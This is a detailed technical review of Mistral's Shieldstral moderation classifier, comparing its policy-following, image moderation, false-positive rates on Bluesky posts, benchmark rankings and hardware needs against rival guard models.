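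Suppose an online marketplace bans knives but allows kitchen knives and antiques. The operator could ask, "Does this listing offer a knife that is neither a kitchen knife nor an antique?" The model would have to recognise a knife and then check both exceptions. A real rulebook might also define an antique and include a rule for listings with no date. All of this would be hard to fit into one question, and Mistral's test has nothing comparable.

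### Models that accept longer policies

Other developers have designed classifiers for longer policies, including gpt-oss-safeguard, SingGuard and AdaGuard. In June 2026, the Chinese company Ant Group introduced SingGuard, a family of models for text and images (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026). In September, researchers at two Chinese universities introduced AdaGuard, with a focus on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

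| Model | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | A yes-or-no question, some context, and text or an image | A score between 0 and 1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | One or more written policies and a text | A verdict and the model's reasoning |
| SingGuard | A list of rules, with exceptions if needed, and text or images | A verdict, the rule that the content breaks and, if requested, the reasoning |
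| AdaGuard | A list of 1 to 100 rules and a record of an agent's actions | A short analysis and a list of every broken rule |

#### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to its announcement, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts when it applied a policy. The company recommends the approach for new or changing harms, for subjects that need careful judgment, and for operators who don't have enough examples to train a classifier.

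OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for texts judged under several policies at once. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was correct on every policy for 43.6 per cent of the texts, compared with 32.1 per cent for the general-purpose model it came from, 43.2 per cent for OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking and 52.2 per cent for Safety Reasoner.

Because a single mistake counts as a failure, the accuracy on each policy must be higher than 43.6 per cent. If the mistakes were independent, it would be about 85 per cent with five policies, or about 92 per cent with ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the result can't be compared directly with Mistral's.

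OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy the model received.

#### SingGuard

SingGuard can answer immediately or go through the rules one by one first. Bai and colleagues tested it on four equal groups of samples, 2,000 in total, in which the correct answer depended on the rules supplied. The figures show accuracy in per cent. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general-purpose model for text and images.

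| Content and rules | SingGuard, immediate answer | SingGuard, with reasoning | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally harmful, and a new rule bans it | 76.4 | 75.8 | 52.4 |
| Normally acceptable, but a new rule bans it | 54.2 | 57.0 | 38.0 |
| Normally harmful, but no supplied rule bans it | 68.0 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| Normally acceptable, and no supplied rule bans it | 89.2 | 91.6 | 94.4 |
| Average | 72.0 | 74.2 | 64.7 |

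SingGuard did worst when a new rule banned content that would normally be acceptable, as a gaming forum might ban posts about cheating. Even with reasoning, it missed 43 per cent of these cases. Mistral's test doesn't include any such cases, because every text in the test is harmful.

SingGuard was better than Qwen3-VL-8B at enforcing new rules but slightly worse at allowing content that no rule banned. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in DynaGuard, which often still labeled content "unsafe" after they deleted the relevant rule. Training a model to detect harm may make it worse at following permissive policies. Shieldstral's training pairs should help, since they include harmful texts with the answer "no", but Mistral did not test the effect of removing a rule from a longer policy.

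Reasoning raised SingGuard's average by only 2.2 points and increased the time per sample from 0.43 to 7.28 seconds. A hybrid mode achieved most of that improvement, averaging 73.8 per cent at 0.67 seconds per sample. It compares the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", much as Shieldstral compares "yes" and "no", and reasons only when the two are close. An operator could do something similar by sending Shieldstral's uncertain cases to a reasoning model.

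#### AdaGuard

AdaGuard's training examples include the same record paired with different rules, and the same rules paired with different actions. A small change in a rule's wording can matter. For example, an agent that tries to delete a file and fails breaks a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them.

Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on 10,939 examples, starting from Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed taxonomy. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught only 26 per cent of the violations in their 1,000-example test when given a policy in its prompt, while AdaGuard-8B caught 82 per cent. A model with a fixed taxonomy can therefore learn to use written rules from far fewer examples than the 4.4 million that Mistral generated, at least when the test resembles the training data.

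In 89.5 per cent of cases, AdaGuard-8B correctly judged whether an agent had broken any rule, and in 77.1 per cent it listed exactly the right rules. Accuracy was similar for policies of 51 to 100 rules, at 88.4 and 77.2 per cent, but those examples also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

On DynaBench, a test from DynaGuard's developers, AdaGuard's accuracy was 76.8 per cent, compared with 80.1 for DynaGuard-8B. On AdaGuard's own test, DynaGuard-8B scored 64.1. Each model did better on the test from its own developers, which is a reason for caution about Mistral's result too. Mistral generated its test pairs by a method similar to the one used for Shieldstral's training pairs, although Shieldstral still scored below two rivals.

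Feng and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a separate probability for each rule. This resembles asking Shieldstral one question per rule. Jev had the highest accuracy on DynaBench, 83.6 per cent, so a model can apply written policies well without producing an analysis. On AdaGuard's test, where policies have up to 100 rules, Jev correctly judged whether there was any violation in 82.4 per cent of cases. But only 40 per cent of the rules it flagged had been broken, compared with 85 per cent for AdaGuard-8B. An operator who turns a long rulebook into separate Shieldstral questions could also get many false flags.

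## How does it judge images, and how well?

Mistral's test of new policies contains only text, so its evidence on images comes from three public benchmarks. On these, Shieldstral averages an F1 of 83.8 per cent, 6.2 points above OmniGuard-7B, the best of the five rivals Mistral ran. On this basis, Mistral claims "a new state of the art on multimodal moderation" in its announcement.

### How an image enters the request

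To check an image, the operator's software sends the Instruct and Query text first, then the image, then any caption or question that came with it. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns them into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text tokens.

The order matters because each token in the language model can draw only on what comes before it. The policy comes before the image, so the model can pick out the details in the image that are relevant to the question. The caption comes last and can draw on both. The vision encoder, however, processes the image without the question. Mistral applied LoRA only to the language model, so the safety training didn't teach the encoder to detect anything new.

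### Harmless parts, harmful together

For datasets that combine images and text, Mistral trained the model on three kinds of question: whether the image alone is unsafe, whether the text alone is unsafe, and whether the combination is unsafe. The combination counts as unsafe if either part is. A photo of a stabbing with the caption "What is shown in this picture?" would get the answers yes, no and yes.

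This rule misses posts in which a harmless image and a harmless caption are harmful together. Suppose someone posts a photo of people praying at a mosque with the caption "Time to call pest control." The photo and the caption are each harmless alone, but the post is hateful. Under Mistral's rule, the answer to all three questions would be no. Shieldstral may still catch some of these posts, since it starts from a general-purpose model that can relate a caption to a picture. But training on the rule doesn't teach it to do so, and any such pairs in the training data would have taught it the wrong answer.

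SingGuard's developers generated training and test examples for this problem by splitting a harmful request between an image and a text. *SingGuard*'s comparison of benchmarks lists no such cases in VLGuard or UnsafeBench, two of the three that Mistral used. The third contains only images, so Mistral's scores don't measure how well Shieldstral handles these split requests. Hateful Memes would be a better test because a meme's meaning often depends on both the picture and the words. The best open model in SingGuard's comparison scored 86.8 on it, but Mistral gives no result for Shieldstral.

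The rule also doesn't allow a caption to make an image acceptable. A close-up of a deep wound might break a policy against gore but be fine in a first-aid lesson. Under Mistral's rule, the wound makes the whole post unsafe whatever the caption says. An operator could mention first-aid lessons in the Instruct field, but would need to test whether that is enough.

### Finding enough unsafe images

Mistral couldn't rewrite harmless photos into harmful ones as it did with text, and public datasets of unsafe images are fewer, smaller and narrower than those for text. To get around this shortage, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, used seven image generators to make 26.8 million candidate images, added 211 million from the web, and kept about 747,000 after filtering. Mistral mostly varied the questions instead.

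Shieldstral's training images came from three sources. Moderation datasets supplied the violations, and collections of clean images supplied safe examples. Mistral also used general image classification and object detection datasets, turning their labels into yes-or-no questions unrelated to safety. These questions may help the model apply unusual policies. For example, a marketplace that bans photos of knives needs a model that can recognise a knife even when the photo doesn't look dangerous.

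A language model then wrote about 2,000 question wordings for 14 subcategories of sexual, violent, hateful and illegal content. Some were reversed, such as "Is this image safe from violence?", so answering "yes" for every violent picture would sometimes be wrong.

Most ordinary photos are easy negatives, because a picture of a beach looks nothing like a picture of an assault. Mistral therefore added harder negatives by pairing images with questions about neighbouring categories. These resemble its contrastive pairs for text, with one image and different questions. *Shieldstral* doesn't describe pairing one question with two similar images, such as a medical photo of a naked body and a pornographic one. Telling those images apart may matter more to an operator than telling apart two kinds of harm.

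Finally, Mistral filtered the samples with a vision–language reranker, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. If an image is labelled as violent but scores as a poor match for that description, the label may be wrong. Mistral used a lenient cut-off for violations, because it had few of them, and a stricter one for the more plentiful negatives, the images that don't violate the policy. The violations therefore probably contain more labelling mistakes. The stricter filter may also have removed useful negatives. A toy gun looks like a weapon, so the filter could easily remove an image of one that was correctly labelled "no". Shieldstral would then be trained on fewer of the harmless images that are easiest to flag by mistake.

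### What the three benchmarks test

VLGuard has 1,000 test samples, each with an image and a user's request about it. UnsafeBench has 2,037 images without requests. Some are real photos and others are AI-generated.

The LlavaGuard benchmark also consists of images alone. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a guard model of the same name. Human annotators sorted the images into nine categories of harm, including some that text benchmarks rarely cover, such as nudity and disasters. The researchers also added policy exceptions by taking unsafe images, declaring their categories acceptable and changing the correct answers to "safe".

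The F1 scores on Mistral's model card are:

| Model | VLGuard | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 97.7 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 83.8 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 88.5 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 84.2 | 67.7 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 69.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 71.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 61.3 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.9 | 30.8 | 21.9 | 37.5 |

OmniGuard accepts several kinds of media and reasons before giving its verdict. ShieldGemma 2 is Google's 4-billion-parameter image classifier. Shieldstral has about half as many parameters as OmniGuard but beats it by 9.2 points on both VLGuard and UnsafeBench. On the LlavaGuard benchmark, its lead is only 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much on 720 images.

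LlavaGuard-7B wins its own benchmark by more than 9 points. It had an advantage because Helff and colleagues trained it on 4,571 samples from the same dataset, with the same annotators' judgments and the same style of policy.

Shieldstral's F1 of 72.0 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that flagged everything would score about 61. That baseline assumes that about 44 per cent of the test samples are unsafe, as implied by the precision, recall and balanced accuracy that Helff and colleagues report for their model. Mistral's figure may not be exactly comparable, since some of the images were no longer available. Helff and colleagues describe 824 test samples and Mistral lists 720.

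The policy exceptions may have lowered the score too. A model needs to be given the allowed category to get these cases right, and Mistral doesn't say whether it included the changed policies in Shieldstral's requests. If Mistral asked the same general question about every image, Shieldstral would have lost points for flagging violent images that the benchmark's policy allowed. Nemotron 3.5 would have had the same problem, because Mistral ran it with its default categories.

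### Why some rivals do badly on images alone

Calvi and colleagues attribute the weak results of Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5 to the models' focus on conversations. Both check whether a user is asking for something harmful or an assistant is providing it. A photo of a gun with the question "How do I get this past airport security?" fits that task well. The photo alone contains no request, so a model that looks for harmful requests may call it safe even if the platform bans pictures of guns.

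Tests by other researchers support this explanation. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an earlier Meta model, caught less than 1 per cent of the unsafe images in Helff and colleagues' test. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 scored 63.9 on VLGuard but 18.3 on the LlavaGuard benchmark, and Nemotron 3.5 scored 88.2 on VLGuard but 43.0 on LlavaGuard.

But the image-only benchmarks also seem to be harder. Shieldstral's score is 16 points lower on UnsafeBench than on VLGuard, and OmniGuard's and Nemotron's scores drop by about the same amount. Llama Guard 4 can also recognise some harmful images without a request. In SingGuard's tests, it scored 84.9 on a set of pornographic and ordinary images.

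Of the three benchmarks, VLGuard most resembles moderating a chatbot that accepts pictures, and UnsafeBench most resembles moderating a photo-sharing site. None of them tests how well Shieldstral judges whether a chatbot's reply to a picture is safe, although it accepts such replies as input.

### Is it the state of the art?

Shieldstral has the highest average of the six models Mistral ran, on three benchmarks in English. Mistral left out several strong rivals. One is GuardReasoner-VL, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes as a reasoning guard model for text and images with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Another is SingGuard. Wang and colleagues' SafeAtlas Guard appeared in August, too late for Mistral's comparison. Their published scores on the same benchmarks are:

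| Model | VLGuard | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 97.7 | 81.8 | 72.0 | Mistral |
| SingGuard-8B | 95.1 | 78.8 | – | SingGuard's developers |
| SingGuard-4B | 93.0 | 80.0 | – | SingGuard's developers |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 90.3 | 84.2 | – | SingGuard's developers |
| SafeAtlas Guard-4B | 95.5 | – | 69.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 94.1 | – | 71.7 | Wang and colleagues |

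Taken at face value, the scores put Shieldstral first on only one of the three benchmarks, VLGuard. GuardReasoner-VL beats it by 2.4 points on UnsafeBench, and LlavaGuard-7B leads on the third.

They can't settle the ranking, however, because the same model can get very different scores from different testers:

| Model and benchmark | Mistral | SingGuard's developers | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
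| LlavaGuard on VLGuard | 69.5 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 on VLGuard | 59.9 | 65.1 | 63.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 on UnsafeBench | 30.8 | 48.5 | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 on LlavaGuard | 70.0 | – | 43.0 |
| LlavaGuard on LlavaGuard | 81.4 | – | 75.6 |

The precision and recall that Helff and colleagues report for LlavaGuard-7B give an F1 of about 90 on their benchmark, higher than either figure in the last row. Some testers may have used different versions of the model, worded the policy differently, or handled missing images and unreadable answers differently. Scores for one model on one benchmark differ by up to 33 points, so a 2.4-point gap between two models in separate studies is weak evidence about which is better.

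The thresholds also differ. Wang and colleagues used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each benchmark, settling on 20 out of 100 for both VLGuard and LlavaGuard. Mistral kept Shieldstral at 0.5 throughout, which probably understates how well it could do with a tuned threshold, especially since its scores are less extreme for images than for text.

The models' training data also differs, as SingGuard's developers used the training portion of UnsafeBench, while Wang and colleagues used no training data from the benchmarks in their comparison. As with text, Mistral doesn't name its training datasets, so Shieldstral may have trained on other parts of VLGuard or UnsafeBench. SafeAtlas Guard's 95.5 on VLGuard shows that a model can do very well on that benchmark without using its training set.

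A fair comparison would run Shieldstral, SingGuard, GuardReasoner-VL and SafeAtlas Guard on the same images, with the same policy and the same method of choosing thresholds. Until someone does this, Mistral's figures support a lead over the five rivals it tested, but not over every image guard model.

### New policies for images

Mistral hasn't measured how well Shieldstral applies an operator's own rules to images. The training data gives some reason for doubt, because the image questions cover 14 subcategories, compared with 73 narrow categories for the generated text, and there are far fewer image samples. Shieldstral may apply some of what it learned from text to images, but high scores on general safety benchmarks can't show that it does.

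Other image classifiers have struggled when the policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) compared models under five policies. LlavaGuard-7B's scores ranged from 16.7 to 66.1 depending on the policy, and ShieldGemma 2's from 5.6 to 51.1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model with no special safety training, scored 48.7 overall, higher than LlavaGuard-7B (44.2) and ShieldGemma 2 (27.5).

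*PolicyShiftGuard* introduced a larger test, with 2,000 cases and 28 policies that combine seven kinds of risk with five moderation settings. It also found that existing image classifiers were unreliable when the policy changed. Neither study included Shieldstral, but either test would be a good way to check whether its flexibility with text extends to images.

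## What did tests outside Mistral find?

Majumdar and colleagues used a real platform's policy to test Shieldstral on Bluesky posts, some with images. The model found nearly every post that broke the policy, but also flagged about a third of the acceptable ones. HiveTraceLab, which makes a competing guard model, got more favourable results when it compared 35 guard models on standard benchmarks. Shieldstral came fourth and usually answered in about 15 milliseconds.

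### Four groups of Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues work at MPI-SWS and Saarland University in Germany and at INRIA in France. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, dates from September 2026 and has 4,000 posts in four equal groups:

- Random posts are a sample of everything people posted between March and December 2025.
- Moderated posts already had one of nine labels from Bluesky's moderation service, such as "rude", "threat" or "nudity".
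- Near-moderated posts closely resemble the moderated ones but have no label.
- Safe posts come from verified accounts of organisations such as news outlets, universities and governments.

Two of the researchers independently judged every post, and a third settled their disagreements. They counted a post as unsafe if it needed one of Bluesky's labels. Bluesky allows some labelled content, including consensual adult material, so it wouldn't necessarily remove a post they counted as unsafe.

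These are the results for Shieldstral and for Mistral Small 3.2, a general-purpose model that received the same policy. All figures are percentages.

| Group | Posts that are unsafe | Model | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7 | Shieldstral | 34.2 | 7 | 96 | 13 |
| | | Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.7 | 22 | 88 | 35 |
| Near-moderated | 34.6 | Shieldstral | 64.8 | 51 | 96 | 67 |
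| | | Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 61 | 95 | 75 |
| Moderated | 83.7 | Shieldstral | 96.0 | 85 | 97 | 91 |
| | | Mistral Small 3.2 | 93.3 | 86 | 96 | 91 |
| Safe | 0 | Shieldstral | 7.3 | 0 | – | – |
| | | Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 | – | – |

Shieldstral's recall hardly changes between groups, but its F1 ranges from 13 to 91 per cent.

### What happens to 1,000 ordinary posts

Of 1,000 random posts, about 27 are unsafe. Shieldstral catches 26 of them, but it also wrongly flags 316 of the 973 acceptable posts, or 32 per cent. Mistral Small 3.2 catches about 24 unsafe posts and wrongly flags about 75 acceptable ones.

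These counts are approximate. The study's appendix gives the share of unsafe posts as 2.4 per cent, which fits the published precision slightly better. At that rate, Shieldstral would catch 23 of 24 violations and raise 319 false alarms.

The recall is uncertain because there were so few violations. A model that catches 23 of 24 could have a true recall anywhere from about 80 to 99 per cent. The false-positive rate is based on nearly 1,000 acceptable posts, so it should be accurate to within about 3 points. The human labels are also imperfect. The two annotators initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, which is more than the total number of violations. But even if Shieldstral was right about all 31, it still raised at least 285 false alarms.

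Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. At the same rates, Shieldstral would flag roughly 1.3 million of each day's posts, about 1.2 million of them wrongly.

### Why benchmark scores don't predict this

Precision depends on how common violations are. If π is the share of posts that break the policy, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

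precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

A model can have an F1 in the mid-80s on a benchmark where half the items are violations and still flag about a third of acceptable content. Suppose Shieldstral had the same recall (96 per cent) and false-positive rate (32 per cent) on such a benchmark as on the random posts. Its precision would be 75 per cent and its F1 about 84 per cent, close to the 84.9 per cent average that Mistral reports on text benchmarks.

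Shieldstral would need a false-positive rate of about 2.7 per cent at the same recall for half of its flags on the random posts to be correct.

The F1 of 91 per cent on moderated posts is little evidence that Shieldstral can tell unsafe posts from acceptable ones. Because 83.7 per cent of these posts are unsafe, a program that flagged everything would also score 91. Shieldstral came close to that, flagging roughly nine in ten of the acceptable posts. Many of these were hard cases, since Bluesky had labelled all of them. The annotators accepted some posts with mild insults, such as "You're going to hell".

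The near-moderated posts are a better test of borderline content, because flagging every post would give an F1 of only 51 per cent. Shieldstral scored 67 per cent, but it wrongly flagged about half of the acceptable posts, compared with about a third for Mistral Small 3.2.

Shieldstral flagged about 73 of the 1,000 safe posts, which should have been easy to classify. Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6, all general-purpose models, flagged none of them when given the full policy. An operator could reduce the harm from such mistakes by exempting trusted accounts, but this wouldn't help ordinary users, whose acceptable posts Shieldstral flagged more than four times as often.

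### A 3,000-word instruction

The way Majumdar and colleagues ran Shieldstral may have added to the false alarms. They sent ten requests for each post, one for each of Bluesky's nine labels and one for any other unsafe content. Each request put the full policy in the Instruct field and a question about one label in the Query field. They counted a post as flagged if any of the ten scores was above 0.5.

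Asking about one label at a time follows Mistral's advice, but putting all 177 rules of Bluesky's policy in the Instruct field is less usual. *Shieldstral* describes this field as "high-level task framing", and Mistral's published examples are one or two sentences long.

Longer policies helped the general-purpose models. Adding detailed rules to the label definitions roughly halved how often these models flagged posts, probably because the rules include exceptions, such as for swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. Majumdar and colleagues report Shieldstral's results only with the full policy, so it's unclear whether a shorter one would have produced more or fewer false alarms.

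The ten questions also gave Shieldstral ten chances to flag each acceptable post. If the mistakes were independent, a false-positive rate of about 4 per cent per question would produce the overall rate of 32 per cent. The general-purpose models had an easier task because they saw all the labels in one request and chose either one label or "no moderation". Their prompt also made the label for other unsafe content a last resort, whereas a "yes" from Shieldstral to the broad question about such content counted as much as a "yes" to any other question.

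The study reports results only at a threshold of 0.5, so it doesn't show how many false alarms higher thresholds would remove or how many violations they would miss.

The set-up is probably not the whole explanation. The LiteRT community's small test on OpenAI's moderation dataset used neither a long policy nor ten questions, yet Shieldstral still wrongly flagged about 27 per cent of the acceptable samples.

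### Did safety training make the model worse?

Mistral built Shieldstral from Ministral-3-3B, but Majumdar and colleagues compare it with a different general-purpose Mistral model, which they call its "corresponding base model". Their appendix lists that model as Mistral Small 3.2, which can already follow instructions and has 24 billion parameters, more than six times as many as Ministral-3-3B. The results therefore don't show that Mistral's safety training made the model worse at moderation.

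The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of safety training from the effect of size. A fairer test would give the same policy to Ministral-3B-Instruct, the small general-purpose model that Mistral merged into Shieldstral. The comparison is still useful to an operator who could run either model and wants to know which raises fewer false alarms.

Other systems did better than Shieldstral on the random posts by F1, though most of them missed many more violations:

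| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55 | 67 | 60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42 | 67 | 52 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22 | 88 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 4, with Bluesky's policy | 16 | 50 | 24 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100 | 12 | 22 |
| Llama Guard 4, with its own categories | 9 | 42 | 14 |
| Shieldstral | 7 | 96 | 13 |

Bluesky's own moderation has a higher F1 than Shieldstral even though it missed 88 per cent of the violations. Which system is more useful depends on what the operator does with flagged posts. At this threshold, Shieldstral would be a bad choice for removing posts automatically. It could work as a first filter, because it cleared about 66 per cent of the random posts and missed only one or two violations per 1,000 posts. A slower model or human reviewers would then need to check the remaining third.

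Llama Guard 4 also did better on the random posts when it received Bluesky's policy, even though Meta trained it on a fixed taxonomy. But Shieldstral had a higher F1 on the near-moderated posts (67 against 58 per cent) and the moderated posts (91 against 73 per cent).

### A comparison of 35 guard models

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared their company's guard model with 34 others on 44 datasets. They sorted the datasets into 19 groups, 16 of them public, and gave each model an overall score between 0 and 1. For datasets with both harmful and acceptable content, the score combines recall with the share of acceptable items the model lets through. Unlike F1, this combination doesn't depend on how common violations are. But seven of the 19 groups contain only harmful content, so a model can do well on those by flagging everything.

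The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Parameters | Overall score | F1 on ToxicChat (%) | Median time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 8 billion | 0.764 | 55 | 71.8 |
| SingGuard-2B | 2 billion | 0.755 | 54 | 53.4 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 0.743 | 51 | 14.3 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 0.742 | 61 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8 billion | 0.726 | 58 | 152.7 |
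| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | 0.687 | 49 | 54.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.631 | 26 | 86.2 |

HiveTraceLab has an interest in the outcome because its own model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, was in the comparison and beat Shieldstral by only 0.001. Oblakov and colleagues say that such a small difference isn't reliable. They also built three of the 19 groups and used them while developing their model. On the 16 public groups alone, Shieldstral is still fourth and HiveTraceGuard-Pro falls to fifth.

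The ranking supports Mistral's comparison. Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard-8B, Nemotron 3.5, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B finish in the same order as in Mistral's text averages. HiveTraceLab didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, so its results can't confirm Shieldstral's tie with that model, on which Mistral bases its claim about models seven times Shieldstral's size. HiveTraceLab also tested two models that Mistral left out, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B and SingGuard-2B, and both scored higher than Shieldstral.

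Some of the scores may reflect how HiveTraceLab ran the models. SingGuard-4B scored only 0.634, well below the smaller SingGuard-2B. Oblakov and colleagues warn that an unexpectedly low result may come from the code that connects a model to the test. They ran each model once and haven't released their evaluation code.

HiveTraceLab measured Shieldstral's F1 on the Aegis 2.0 responses at 81 per cent, compared with 87.2 in Mistral's tests. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard are close in Mistral's tests, and this split puts Shieldstral ahead on English responses. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 84 and Nemotron 3.5 scored 85, both close to their scores in Mistral's test. HiveTraceLab showed the models each response without the user's prompt, which may have lowered Shieldstral's score more than the others'.

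Shieldstral did poorly on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful. It scored 0.377 on this group of two datasets, compared with 0.870 for YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B. If one dataset contains only harmless prompts and the other only harmful ones, Shieldstral must have wrongly flagged roughly three-quarters of the harmless prompts. Two other leading guard models, Qwen3Guard-8B and SingGuard-2B, had similar scores.

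### The gap on ToxicChat

Shieldstral had the highest ToxicChat score of the 15 models in HiveTraceLab's main comparison, but its F1 of 61 per cent is 23 points below the 84.1 per cent that Mistral reports. Other models also scored lower than in Mistral's tests: Qwen3Guard-8B by 18 points, Nemotron 3.5 by 23 and Llama Guard 4 by 25. So much of the gap probably comes from differences between the two tests that affected every model.

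*ToxicChat* (2023) took its data from conversations with the chatbot Vicuna and aimed to keep harmful messages as rare as in real use. Mistral tested on 2,853 messages and HiveTraceLab on 5,083. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), which introduces a guard model for Taiwanese Mandarin, used a human-labelled set the same size as Mistral's and counted 362 harmful messages in it.

More acceptable messages mean more chances for false alarms. If Shieldstral's precision and recall were both 84.1 per cent on the smaller set, it would have found 304 of the 362 harmful messages and raised 58 false alarms. If the other 2,230 messages were all acceptable and the false-positive rate stayed the same, Shieldstral would raise about 52 more false alarms, and its F1 would fall to about 78 per cent.

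That still leaves a gap of 17 points. Adding acceptable messages to a test can't reduce recall, yet recall seems to have been much lower in HiveTraceLab's test. An F1 of 84.1 per cent requires a recall of at least 73 per cent, even with perfect precision, but HiveTraceLab's group score for ToxicChat implies a recall of about 59 per cent.

ToxicChat's labels could explain part of the gap. The dataset labels toxic messages and jailbreak attempts separately, so a tester has to decide whether a jailbreak attempt counts as harmful when it isn't otherwise toxic. *CourtGuard* (2026), which examined disagreements over the dataset's labels, found that combining the two labels into one verdict can cause systematic differences. It also found many borderline cases of sexual content and harassment, where the answer depends on the policy. HiveTraceLab and Mistral may also have asked Shieldstral different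 questions. Oblakov and colleagues don't explain the gap.

Mistral's ToxicChat result suggests that Shieldstral raises far fewer false alarms on chatbot messages than on Bluesky posts. If 362 of Mistral's 2,853 messages were harmful, an F1 of 84.1 per cent means at most 137 false alarms, or 5.5 per cent of the acceptable messages. The rate on random Bluesky posts was about six times as high. The Bluesky results may therefore not apply to a chatbot's users, and the ToxicChat score is not a reliable guide for a social network.

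### Altered text

Mistral warns on the model card that encoded or otherwise obscured text can make Shieldstral less reliable. HiveTraceLab measured this by comparing ordinary Russian requests with versions that had altered spelling, characters or wording.

| Russian requests | Harmful requests missed | Acceptable requests flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 13% | 4% | 72% |
| Altered text | 24% | 8% | 82% |

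The alterations roughly doubled both kinds of mistake, yet F1 rose by 10 points, as if Shieldstral had become more accurate. F1 rose because of the share of harmful content, again, which was about 8 per cent for the ordinary requests and 43 per cent for the altered ones.

The other guard models also made more mistakes on altered text, and several missed more harmful requests than Shieldstral did. HiveTraceLab wrote this test and used it to develop its own model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, so comparing Shieldstral with that model is less informative than the change in Shieldstral's own error rates.

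Shieldstral also caught 74 per cent of English prompt injections, which are attempts to override a chat model's instructions. The best of the 15 models caught 90 per cent. The test contained no acceptable requests, so it didn't measure false alarms.

### Speed

Shieldstral had a median time of 14.7 milliseconds, the second lowest of the 15 models in the main comparison. It was less than half a millisecond slower than HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which has about a fifth as many parameters and also answers with one token. Nemotron 3.5, which is close to Shieldstral in size, took almost four times as long. Some much smaller classifiers among the 35 models took 7 to 10 milliseconds, but their overall scores were lower.

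The times are useful for comparing models within this test, but an operator may get very different ones. When Oblakov and colleagues ran HiveTraceGuard-Pro with another server configuration, its median time rose from 14.3 to 32.8 milliseconds. They also sent one request at a time, so they didn't measure how quickly a model responds when many users are waiting.

Checking time also depends on the number of questions. Majumdar and colleagues sent ten requests for every post. At 14.7 milliseconds each, these would take about 150 milliseconds if run one after another, and probably longer with a 3,000-word policy in each.

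## What does it take to run it in a product?

The cost of running Shieldstral depends on the hardware and on how many rules an operator has, as the Bluesky study needed ten requests for every post. The hardware requirements are modest, since Mistral says the model fits on one graphics card (GPU) with 16 GB of memory.

### Memory

At Mistral's standard precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so Shieldstral's 3.8 billion parameters take about 7.6 GB. Roughly 0.8 GB of that is the vision encoder, which an operator can leave out if the product only checks text.

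The model also needs working memory. For every token it reads, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that later tokens draw on. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on the base model, lists 26 layers with eight key–value pairs each. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives 128 numbers as the default length of each key or value. At two bytes per number, one token takes

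2 × 26 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 106,496 bytes,

or about 0.1 MB. An input of 32,768 tokens therefore needs about 3.5 GB. With the parameters, that makes 11.1 GB, which leaves almost 5 GB on the card for temporary calculations and other requests. A 500-token message needs only about 53 MB, so the card can hold dozens of them at once.

The operator needs to limit the input length, because an input of 262,144 tokens, the model's theoretical maximum, would need 28 GB of working memory. Mistral's launch command for Shieldstral sets the limit at 32,768 tokens.

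### Compressed versions

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its parameters so that each takes fewer bits. The developer sahilchachra has published quantized versions of Shieldstral for Apple computers. The 8-bit version takes 4.5 GB on disk and up to 5.7 GB of memory, and the 4-bit version takes 2.8 GB on disk and up to 4.0 GB of memory. Both keep the vision encoder at 16 bits.

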